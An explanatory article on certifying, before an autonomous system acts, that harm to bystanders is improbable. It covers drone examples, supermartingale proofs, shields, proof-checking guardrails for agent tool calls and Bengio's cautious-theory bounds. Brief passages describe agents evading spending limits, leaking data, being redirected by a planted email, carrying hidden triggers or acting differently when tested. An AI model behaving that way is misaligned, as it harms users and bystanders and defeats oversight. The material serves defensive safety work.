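# Certifying a Low Probability of Harm to Bystanders Before an Autonomous System Acts

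## What a certificate of low harm claims

A certificate of low harm is a checkable record stating that the probability of an autonomous system's action harming bystanders is below a set threshold, together with the evidence and assumptions behind that statement. A bystander is a person, or the owner of a system or property, who is outside the task and has not accepted its risk. The system may act only if the probability of harm has been shown in advance to be below the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it declines to act or falls back on a default action.

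For decades, safety engineers have required evidence about aircraft, cars and spacecraft, mostly about a design before anyone uses it. The rule above requires evidence again just before the system acts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a terminal or a file system. A monitor intercepts each call before it runs, computes a conservative upper bound on the probability that the call breaks a security policy (by leaking a confidential file, for instance), and blocks the call if the bound exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats the same problem for any action and any harm that either happens or does not.

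*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a study of pre-action checks for software agents, gives practical reasons for checking before an action rather than relying on tests and reviews afterwards. Later checks use a lot of resources and can miss a silent failure, because a test passes if it does not cover the damaged part of a file. A person also cannot audit every action of a fast agent. The reason is simpler for physical harm, since nobody can undo an injury.

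### A drone above a yard

Suppose a delivery drone hovers over a yard, about to land with a parcel. It flies autonomously in the sense of the drone regulation of the European Union (2025), so no remote pilot can intervene. The figures are illustrative. Someone is in the yard with probability 0.02. The drone's detector misses 5 percent of people and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of empty yards. Landing on an occupied yard injures someone with probability 0.1. The threshold is 0.0001, or one injury in 10,000 landings.

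If the drone landed without looking, the probability of injury would be 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, twenty times the threshold. So it looks, and the detector reports "clear". To see what that reading is worth, imagine 100,000 such yards. People are present in 2,000 of them, and the detector misses them in 100. Of the 98,000 empty yards, it correctly reports 88,200 as clear. That makes 88,300 clear readings, 100 of them wrong, and landing on those 100 yards injures someone in 10. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

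P(injury | clear) = 0.1 × (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.1 × 0.001 / 0.883 ≈ 0.00011

The reading has cut the probability of injury by a factor of almost eighteen, and it is still just above the threshold. The drone must look again or abstain. (A second look helps only as far as its errors are independent of the errors of the first, which is a matter for a later section.)

Lowering the detector's miss rate to 4.4 percent would have been enough to permit the landing, but removing every false alarm would not, because the probability of injury would fall only to 0.000102. False alarms do prevent deliveries, since the drone turns away from 9,800 yards with nobody in them.

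The closest real counterpart is *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021), which describes an emergency landing system for a 7-kilogram drone carrying medical equipment over a city at about 120 metres. One component proposes a landing zone from the camera image, and a separate monitor checks that the zone contains no busy road. If the monitor rejects the zone, the drone tries another or, if there isn't time to do so safely, aborts the flight. The monitor runs a neural network several times with parts of it randomly switched off, and accepts a pixel only if the average road score plus three standard deviations is at most 0.125. This check has the form of a certificate, but it is weaker because it limits only the network's score for "road". Converting that score into a probability of injury would require all the other numbers in the yard example.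 The published results are also qualitative, and the monitor still missed many regions containing roads.

### The parts of a certificate

The statement "the risk is 0.00011" leaves out most of what matters. The table lists the parts of a full certificate and shows how each would read for the drone.

| Part | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Action | Land at this spot in this yard |
| Harm event | Physical injury to a person in the landing zone |
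| People covered | Everyone in the yard who has not accepted the risk |
| Time span | From the start of the descent until the rotors stop |
| Information used | How often such yards are occupied; one "clear" reading |
| Method | Bayes' rule |
| Bound | 0.00011, against a threshold of 0.0001 |
| Confidence level | None so far: the calculation treats the error rates as exact |
| Assumptions | The detector errs here as often as it did in tests; this yard is like the yards in the records |
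| Expiry | A few seconds after the reading |
| On refusal | Look again; failing that, fly back with the parcel |

A certificate limits the probability of a precisely defined outcome, called the harm event, and changing that definition can change the verdict. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also includes injury to animals and damage to property and the environment. A drone that is certain to crush a greenhouse but injure no one would pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

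European drone rules call a bystander an "uninvolved person", and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) interprets the term broadly. According to EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?* (2020), people become involved only if they give explicit consent, receive instructions for an emergency, and are free to watch the drone and get out of its way. A notice printed on an event ticket is not enough. On this reading, a customer who ordered the parcel but is busy gardening is still a bystander. So is a passing driver who might crash because the drone distracts them, even if it never touches the car, but the calculation for the yard leaves that driver out.

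Assumptions belong in the record because the bound can depend heavily on them. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent is about to send text to an outside service, and the text draws on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message concerns a protected company and 0.25 that the second does. Both pass a threshold of 0.5 applied to each message separately, but the relevant probability is that at least one of them concerns a protected company. If the two are independent, that probability is about 0.59. If their relationship is unknown, it could be as high as 0.70, or as low as 0.45 if the second concerns a protected company only when the first does. Their proposed monitor computes a bound that holds whatever the correlation, but it blocks some harmless calls as a result.

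Some recent designs for software agents already produce records of this kind. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the record for each action holds the action and its arguments, the state before and after, and formal proofs that the required conditions held in both states. The language model only proposes actions, and a small separate program permits or blocks them. The program checks the second set of conditions after the action has run, so the certificate is incomplete until then. This limits the design's use for drones, because only the checks made before a landing would protect anyone.

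A certificate can expire quickly, because a person can walk into the yard a moment after the detector reports it clear. *PACE* (2026), another system for controlling agents' tool calls, checks nine obligations on every call. One of them is "freshness", which requires that the authorisation still match the current request and state of events.

The last row of the table is there because refusing to act can also hurt people. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in the road because they could not handle a situation safely, and got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department eventually counted 74 incidents of robotaxi interference. None definitively led to an injury, but delaying a fire engine is itself risky. The fallback action therefore needs its own assessment, and at times no available option may meet the threshold.

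### Probability and confidence

The figure of 0.00011 describes the landing, and a separate number describes how far to trust that figure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can claim 95 percent confidence. That percentage describes the forecasting process, and the same is true when the forecast is itself a probability.

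Suppose the drone's 5 percent miss rate came from a test in which engineers showed the detector 100 people and it missed five. The true miss rate might be higher. A standard remedy is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues use for the failure rates of software tools. It is an upper limit on an error rate, calculated so that, if the engineers repeated the whole test many times, the limit would be above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time (the confidence level). For five misses in 100, the limit is about 10.2 percent, and putting it into the formula raises the probability of injury to 0.00023, more than twice the threshold. With 50 misses in 1,000, the observed rate is the same, but the additional evidence lowers the limit to about 6.3 percent, which gives a probability of 0.00014.

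Bengio and colleagues note that their bounds hold only with some probability, and that demanding a higher probability generally makes the bound looser. European guidelines for assessing drone operations use "integrity" for the size of the risk reduction that a safety measure brings and "assurance" for the confidence in that reduction. Guerin and colleagues point out that at the lowest level of assurance, the operator merely declares that the measure works.

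Barrett and colleagues use "confidence" in a second sense, easily confused with the statistical one, to mean a degree of belief in a whole argument, including the parts that no test can settle. They found that an argument with only seven independent components, all of which must hold, needs 99.3 percent confidence in each to reach 95 percent overall. A drone certificate might have a 95 percent confidence level in the statistical sense and deserve much less belief, for example because all the test images came from sunny days.

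### Verification and validation

Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem with the sunny test images. This is why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes that a system or action meets its stated specification, and validation establishes that the specification and the model behind it match the world and what people need. NASA's systems engineering handbook summarizes the two as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" For the drone, a verifier (the program or body that checks the certificate, separate from whatever proposed the landing) can recompute Bayes' rule and compare the result with the threshold. Validation covers whether 2 percent is the right figure for this yard and whether "injury in the landing zone" includes what the neighbours care about.

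The distinction holds even for a mathematical proof. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a study in logic of what safety proofs can guarantee, the guarantee depends on a sound verifier, one that accepts only genuine proofs, and on an adequate definition of safety. If the definition is poor, the theorem may be true but have little to do with what people mean by safety. Koopman and Widen recount an incident that suggests how this could happen on a street. A robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person underneath. A calculation that assumed the vehicle's picture of its surroundings was correct could well have rated pulling over as safe.

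### Certifying the system or certifying each action

Most certification today applies to systems. In NASA's usage, a design is certified once, and every unit built then goes through a smaller set of acceptance tests. Neither step assesses a particular landing. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose a certificate that lists permitted pairs of use and context, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Their example is a drone that must land in place if it loses its wireless connection. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone is more likely to land on a delivery robot in a city than in a suburb, and a permit for one need not cover the other. Revision is needed because a case for certification made before deployment can go out of date once the system is in use. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) proposes monitors that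 keep testing the case during operation.

Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues for certifying each action separately. He writes that general tests of a system are spot checks, and that passing them does not show that the system is safe in untested conditions. In the yard example, suppose that the 2 percent figure is an average over four quiet yards, each occupied 0.5 percent of the time, and one busy yard, occupied 8 percent of the time. After a clear reading, the probability of injury is 0.000028 in a quiet yard and 0.00048 in the busy one. A certificate for each action would allow a landing in a quiet yard and forbid one in the busy yard by a wide margin, whereas a certificate based on the average would treat them alike.

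Whether a drone meets the threshold can also depend on whether the injury rate is per attempted delivery or per landing. A drone that lands after every clear reading injures someone in 10 of the original 100,000 yards. That is exactly 0.0001 per attempted delivery, which just meets the threshold, because attempts that end in refusal count as harmless. The rate per landing is 0.00011, which fails.

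But a certificate for each action cannot replace the older kind. The miss rate in the drone's calculation comes from tests of the detector as a system, and someone must examine the verifier before its approvals can be trusted. In practice, people disagree about how much to rely on each kind of certificate.

### Five views and four questions

One view is that a system should prove its action safe within a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the main statement of this view, bases the guarantee on a world model, a mathematical safety specification and a verifier. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody knows which model is right, and would judge an action by the most cautious of the plausible theories. A third approach assumes less about how the world works and chooses the threshold by how well it performed on past cases. Others would focus on certifying the whole system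 before use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) reports the engineer Mary Cummings's argument that such certification is urgent while meaningful human control of autonomous technology remains so hard to achieve. The last view is that a number can never be grounds for authorising lethal force. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a prominent supporter of this view, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack human targets, as *Meaningful human command* (2023) records.

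These views differ on how good the information behind a certificate is and how small a probability the available evidence can support. They also differ on where the threshold should lie, how many actions it should cover, and what a human reviewer adds to a certificate that a machine has already checked.

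## The view that an action should be proved safe within a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues argue that developers of an AI system used in a dangerous setting should have to supply a mathematical guarantee that it is safe. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to meet exacting standards, and argue that an AI system that could do as much damage should be held to standards at least as high.

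### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee depends on three components. A world model predicts what would happen if the system produced a given output. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable and the maximum allowed probability of the others. A verifier then establishes that the system, or a single output from it, satisfies the specification within the model.

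For the delivery drone, the model would describe the wind, the drone's response to it and the movements of anyone in the yard. The specification could limit the probability of injury to 1 in 10,000, and the verifier would check a proof of that limit before the descent. Nobody would need to understand the neural network that picked the landing spot, because the guarantee would cover the proposed landing itself. Without a world model, a verifier could still prove that the drone descends only after a "clear" reading, but it could not prove anything about whether the descent would injure someone.

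On this view, the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. People are the hardest part to model. The model can list things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for each possibility on the list.

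World models range from black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Verification ranges from ad hoc tests, through sound bounds on the probability of failure, to a proof short enough for a person to read. Specifications are routine to write for some physical tasks, such as avoiding collisions, but hard to write for open-ended ones. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler proxy for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

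Bengio's co-authors share his objection that spot checks can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Conditions can also change after a test. A car might drive a million miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

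The paper draws a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This supports having a theory but not giving up tests, and the paper recommends a portfolio that includes both.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme Dalrymple launched based on these ideas. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. That success would then help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the guarantee first.

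Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons why the programme changed course. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning specialised models to building tools that any AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

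ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

None of these reasons is a failure of the mathematics, but the change does mean that less evidence will come from cases like the drone. It is easier to prove things about software, because a program's text already describes precisely what the machine should do, while nobody has an equally precise description of a yard.

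### How a probability can be proved

Ammann wants specifications that can express an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. One form of evidence she lists is the supermartingale, a tool from probability theory that can prove such a bound without examining every possible course of events.

Suppose that the drone has refused to land and is backing away from a person in gusty wind. Each second, its distance from the person grows by one metre with probability 0.6 and shrinks by one metre with probability 0.4, whatever happened before. The person is injured if the distance reaches zero. The drone could follow infinitely many paths, so the proof works instead with a function V that gives every state a danger score. V must meet three conditions:

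1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every harmful state.
3. From any state that is not harmful, the average score after the next step is no higher than the score now.

If V meets all three, the probability of ever reaching harm is at most the score at the start.

To see why, imagine a very large number of flights from the same starting point, and freeze the score of any flight at the moment it causes harm. By the third condition, the average score over all the flights never rises above its starting value. Each flight that has caused harm contributes at least 1 to that average, and no flight contributes less than 0, so the share of harmful flights cannot exceed the average. If the starting score were 0.01 and 2 percent of flights had caused harm, the average would be at least 0.02, which the third condition rules out. In symbols, with sₙ for the state after n steps:

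P(harm within n steps) ≤ average of V(sₙ) ≤ V(s₀)

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound covers a flight of any length.

For the drone, a suitable score at distance d is V(d) = (2/3)^d. It is never negative, and it equals 1 at distance zero. The third condition takes one line to check:

0.6 × (2/3)^(d+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(d−1) = (2/3)^d × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^d

The average does not change, so a drone that starts 20 metres away has a probability of at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003, of ever injuring the person. For this bound to meet the threshold of 0.0001 from the yard example, the drone must start at least 23 metres away, or 35 metres for a limit of one in a million.

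Finding a function such as (2/3)^d is harder than checking it. For complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as V. Ammann's programme relies on AI to do the computationally demanding search and a small trusted program to check the result. This suits a certificate for each action, because the check doesn't depend on the reliability of whatever proposed V.

The bound depends on the probabilities assumed in the model. Suppose the wind is a little worse than the model assumes, and the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The risk from 35 metres is then (9/11)^35, or about 0.0009, some 900 times the limit of one in a million. The proof contains no mistake, but its third condition fails in the real world because the score rises by about 4 percent a second on average. If the odds were even, a drone that kept flying would eventually hit the person from any starting distance.

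A more cautious modeller could claim only that the drone moves away with probability at least 0.55. The score (9/11)^d meets the third condition for every probability in that range, even if the wind changes the probability from second to second. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests the same approach for human behaviour, using a set of possibilities instead of a prediction. With this weaker claim, a limit of one in a million requires 69 metres instead of 35, so the drone could never obtain the certificate in a small yard.

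### Shields

The drone in this example can behave in only one way. When a system can choose between actions, engineers often model its situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the action. A shield is a program that uses such a model to block actions that are too dangerous and leaves the system to choose among the rest.

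The shield first calculates, for every state s, the lowest probability of harm that any behaviour could achieve from there. Call it r(s). It is 1 in a harmful state. Elsewhere it is the risk of the best available action, where the risk of an action a is the average of r over the states that might follow:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

Here s′ runs over the possible next states, and r is the smallest function that satisfies these rules everywhere. The shield permits an action if its risk is within the threshold.

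The drone could also have a second action, hovering for another look, while the distance is as likely to shrink as to grow. Backing away is always safer, so r is (2/3)^d. At 35 metres, hovering carries a risk of about 0.00000074, so a shield with a limit of one in a million permits it. At 34 metres, even backing away is slightly over the limit, and the shield can only require the less dangerous action.

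This rule does not limit the risk of the whole flight, because each approval assumes that the drone will be as cautious as possible from then on. A drone that hovers whenever the shield permits will repeatedly drift back to 34 metres, and if the flight never ended it would be certain to injure the person eventually, even though every hover met the limit. A stricter shield permits only actions that do not raise the danger score on average. The starting score then bounds the risk of the whole flight, whichever permitted actions the drone chooses, but with this score the drone is never allowed to hover, because hovering raises it by about 8 percent.

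A shield of this kind needs a risk figure for every state in the model before the system starts. That is feasible when the state is a distance in metres, but not for an assistant whose state includes a mailbox, a bank account and the web. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) cites shield synthesis from 2015 and shielded reinforcement learning from 2018 as examples of the shield approach. The paper instead requires the agent to prove that the particular action it proposes is acceptable.

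### Software agents that submit a proof with each call

Two other designs from 2026 have similar names but different requirements. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Executable Proof-Constrained Action framework, in which a logic solver tests each request against fixed rules. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a "proof" is a record that lets others reconstruct and audit a decision.

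| | Proof-Carrying Contracts | Executable Proof-Constrained Action | Proof-Carrying Agent Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check establishes | The call keeps the contract in every case the model allows | The request does not contradict the current state or the rules | The action took the route that policy requires, and others can replay the decision |
| Who checks | A small proof checker, separate from the agent | The Z3 logic solver, isolated from the agent | A governance program, and a person for some actions |
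| Assumed about the tools | Their models cover everything the tools can do | Each action does exactly what its structured form states | Platforms report what they ran, some only afterwards |
| Average time per check | None reported | 0.44 milliseconds | 0.35 milliseconds |
| Refusals | None reported | No harmless request blocked and no attack let through, in the author-built scenarios | 25.0% blocked, 29.2% sent to a person, 20.8% simulated first |

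The main example from Ciliberto and colleagues is a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires any hotel to have a rating of at least 7. The agent runs in a sealed environment and can act outside it only through a program called the Airlock. For each tool call, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove: in every situation consistent with what the agent can see, everything the tool might do complies with the contract, including partway through the operation. The agent supplies a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

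Suppose the agent tries to book a hotel that is rated 5, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The statement the agent must prove is false, so no valid proof exists and the call does not run. The same happens if a planted email persuades the agent to send the passport elsewhere. The Airlock does not have to detect the commission or recognise the email as a trick. Since the world may change while the agent looks for a proof, the proof must state how many of the Airlock's own control steps may pass before the call, and must hold for every state that those steps could lead to.

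Wu and colleagues make the check faster by testing only whether an action is consistent with the rules. The agent fills in a structured request, and the solver blocks the call if the request, the current state and the rules cannot all be true together. This is weaker than proving the action safe when some facts are unknown. For example, if an account holds somewhere between 500 and 1,500 euros and the rules forbid an overdraft, a transfer of 1,000 euros is consistent with the rules because the balance might be 1,500, but it could still overdraw the account. The Airlock would refuse the transfer because the agent could not prove it safe for every possible balance. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the solver has the relevant facts and that each action has one predictable effect.

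They describe their experiments as illustrations rather than benchmarks. In one, agents tried to get around a limit on transfers by splitting a large payment into small ones. In another, an agent tried over twelve rounds to smuggle data out of a simulated company. A perfect score in scenarios the authors built themselves shows that the mechanism works as intended, but it gives little idea of how many harmless requests the mechanism would refuse in an office.

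Wang's refusal figures are less informative than they look. The 96 test cases included 24 that the system should block, 28 that it should send to a person and 20 that it should simulate first. The system classified every case correctly, so its refusal rates only reflect the mix of cases in the test set, which is not public. On platforms that report an action only after it has run, the system can record harm but cannot prevent it.

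Ciliberto and colleagues have yet to measure how long agents take to find proofs, or how often they fail to find one. A safe call may not run because the agent cannot prove it safe in time. They want future evaluations to count completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, so that a system that blocks everything does not look like a success.

### Keeping a rule and avoiding harm

A valid proof that an agent will keep a rule shows that the probability of breaking it is zero within the proof's model of the world. This does not by itself bound the probability that the agent harms someone, because validation must still establish whether keeping the rule prevents the harm event.

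*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* reports a test that suggests how large the gap can be. The test placed unsafe actions in the path of an agent working on a set of files. Conditions checked in Lean stopped 67 percent of them, short of the 95 percent target, and blocked none of the harmless actions. A list of forbidden patterns stopped 28 percent of the unsafe actions. The paper attributes the misses to clauses missing from the conditions, so a third of the unsafe actions could get through even if every proof was correct.

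This gap is especially likely to affect bystanders. The travel contract protects the family and the agency because they wrote it. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement can serve its parties while harming others, and they leave it to other institutions to decide which agreements to permit. A certificate of low harm would need clauses that protect people who took no part in negotiating them.

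Even with the right clauses, turning a proof into a probability takes one more step:

P(harm) ≤ P(some assumption fails) + P(harm while the assumptions hold)

If the rule excludes the harm event, the proof makes the last term zero. All of the risk then comes from the first term, the probability that the assumptions fail. Meeting a threshold of 0.0001 therefore requires evidence that they fail in fewer than one call in 10,000, and none of the three designs provides such a figure. For a drone in the wind, the last term cannot be zero, because a gust can cause an injury even when the model is right. A supermartingale can bound that term, but somebody must still estimate the first.

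### The model and the world

The standard objection to this approach is that a proof covers a model and never the world, a point that Ciliberto and colleagues credit to a 1985 work by Smith. In practice, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not describe.

Ciliberto and colleagues respond with two conditions that would close the gap. The system's records must continue to describe the world accurately while it acts, and the contract's clauses must be enough to protect what the parties care about. With these conditions added to their other assumptions, they prove safety in the world as well as in the records. This does not remove the objection, but it helps investigators know where to look after an accident, and it lets the parties agree in advance on who is responsible for each assumption.

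*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* goes further and argues that the objection applies to every method. Any claim of safety depends on beliefs about the world, and with a model they are at least written down where regulators and the public can challenge them. That is true, but the methods fail in different ways. A test flight is exposed to whatever gusts occur, including kinds nobody thought of, whereas a proof covers only what someone put in the model. This seems a good reason to test the model as well as the system.

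They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument applies at best to harm from deliberate plans, and a drone can injure someone without planning anything. Even if a neural network contains an accurate model, a verifier cannot use it without being able to read it.

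Monitoring offers some protection. Under this proposal, a monitor would check observations against the model while the system runs and hand control to a trustworthy backup if the two disagree. It would catch large errors sooner than small ones. Over 100 seconds, the drone's model predicts about 60 moves away from the person, and the worse wind would produce about 55. Chance alone typically shifts the count by about 5, so the monitor could easily miss the difference in that time.

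Their most direct answer is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.0001 and 100 steps, the allowance for error is about 1 percent, a hundred times the yard's threshold. The bound is also very loose when the error is small but constant. The two sets of wind odds differ by 0.05 at every step, so the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only (0.95)^100, or about 0.6 percent, when the true figure from 35 metres is above 99.9 percent. The range of odds used earlier gives a far tighter bound for the same uncertainty, but only if the true odds lie inside the range. Somebody has to decide how wide to make it, or else weight rival models by how well each fits the data.

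## The view that the most cautious plausible theory should decide

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* starts by weighting rival theories by how well they fit the data. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of where the observations come from, and each gives its own probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues assume only that the list of theories includes the true one, without knowing which it is, whereas a shield needs one correct model of the world.

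Proponents compare this view to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. If the committee votes, it may outvote that member. If it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the figure cannot be lower than the right member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, though, and for almost any action somebody can invent a theory that predicts disaster. The method therefore needs a rule for excluding theories, and its usefulness depends largely on that rule.

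### Three theories about a software patch

Suppose an agent proposes to install a patch on a hospital's server. The harm event is an interruption to a service patients depend on, and the threshold is 0.01. Three theories remain plausible given the data. The figures are illustrative.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is compatible with everything on the server | 0.90 | 0.001 |
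| The patch conflicts with an older component under heavy load | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| The server runs an undocumented program that the patch may disable | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.005 = 0.0077. A guardrail (a check that blocks actions that are too risky) would allow the patch if it used this average.

The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. With the theories ranked from most to least probable, a theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

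An α of 0.05 keeps the theory about the older component, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, and excludes the theory about the undocumented program, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The bound is then 0.02, and the guardrail blocks the patch. An α of 0.005 keeps all three theories and raises the bound to 0.5.

One argument for using the average is that, if the posteriors are right, about 0.77 percent of many unrelated decisions like this one would end in harm, which is within the limit. But about two thirds of that figure comes from a theory with a posterior of only 1 percent. If the agent installs the same patch on 100 identical servers, it will probably do little damage, but it has a 1 percent chance of interrupting about 50 services. The average alone doesn't reveal this risk, which the cautious bound reflects if α is small enough.

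### What the two propositions guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for simple data and another for the data an agent is likely to encounter. Both assume that the theories can be numbered in a list, possibly an infinite one, and that the true theory, τ*, had a positive probability P(τ*), called its prior, before any data came in.

Proposition 3.3 also assumes that the theories are distinct and that the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. It selects the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm:

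τ̃ maximises P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ)

Once there are enough observations,

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ P(harm | action, τ̃)

The reason is that, with enough data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. For the patch, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so the rule selects the undocumented program and gives a bound of 0.5.

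The proposition does not give the number of observations needed, and with fewer the rule can fail badly. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.99 and gives harm a probability of 0.01, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.01 and gives harm a probability of 0.5. The products of posterior and harm probability are 0.0099 and 0.005, so the rule selects the first theory and yields 0.01 when the real probability is 0.5.

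Proposition 4.5 needs neither independent observations nor a waiting period. This matters because an agent's own actions change what it observes. Let δ be the probability of failure that the designer will accept, so that 1 − δ is the confidence level. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, τ) among the theories that α keeps

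The proof uses a supermartingale, like the danger score for the drone in gusty wind. Here the danger is that misleading data push the true theory off the list, and the score is

V = δ × P(τ*) / P(τ* | data)

V starts at δ, and it reaches 1 if the posterior of the true theory falls to δ times its prior. Because the true theory generates the data, the average of V never rises. The probability that V reaches 1 at any point in the run is therefore at most δ, however many actions the agent proposes. If V stays below 1, the posterior of the true theory stays above α, so the theory stays on the list.

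The condition requires a small α. If the three theories about the patch began with equal priors of 1/3, an α of 0.05 requires δ to be above 0.15, so the confidence level is below 85 percent. For 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below about 0.0167. With 1,024 equally likely theories and the same δ, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. No theory is excluded at the start, and one can be excluded only after its posterior has fallen to about a twentieth of its prior.

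The designer must also count δ as part of the risk, because the bound may be wrong with that probability. To meet the drone's threshold of 0.0001, δ would have to be below 0.0001, and with 1,024 theories, α would have to be below about 0.0000001.

### A true theory that is missing from the list

Neither proposition applies if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and only two theories, one giving heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. However many tosses are observed, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

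A longer list would make such an omission less likely. It could include every theory that can be written as a computer program, with each extra bit of length halving the prior. But a true theory of 1,000 bits, about as long as two lines of text, would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be even smaller. A broad list protects the guarantee but keeps a vast number of pessimistic theories under consideration.

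### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards. There are 10 arms, each with a visible pattern of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden pattern determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each reward includes random noise. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden patterns is a theory, and all have the same prior.

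If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several thresholds.

| Guardrail | Probability of harm it uses | Deaths and reward |
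|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's, which no real guardrail could know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at 0.1 |
| Average | The average over all theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | The theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Few deaths and little reward |
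| Proposition 4.5 | The highest among the theories that α keeps | Few deaths and little reward with α near 0; frequent deaths with α near 1 |

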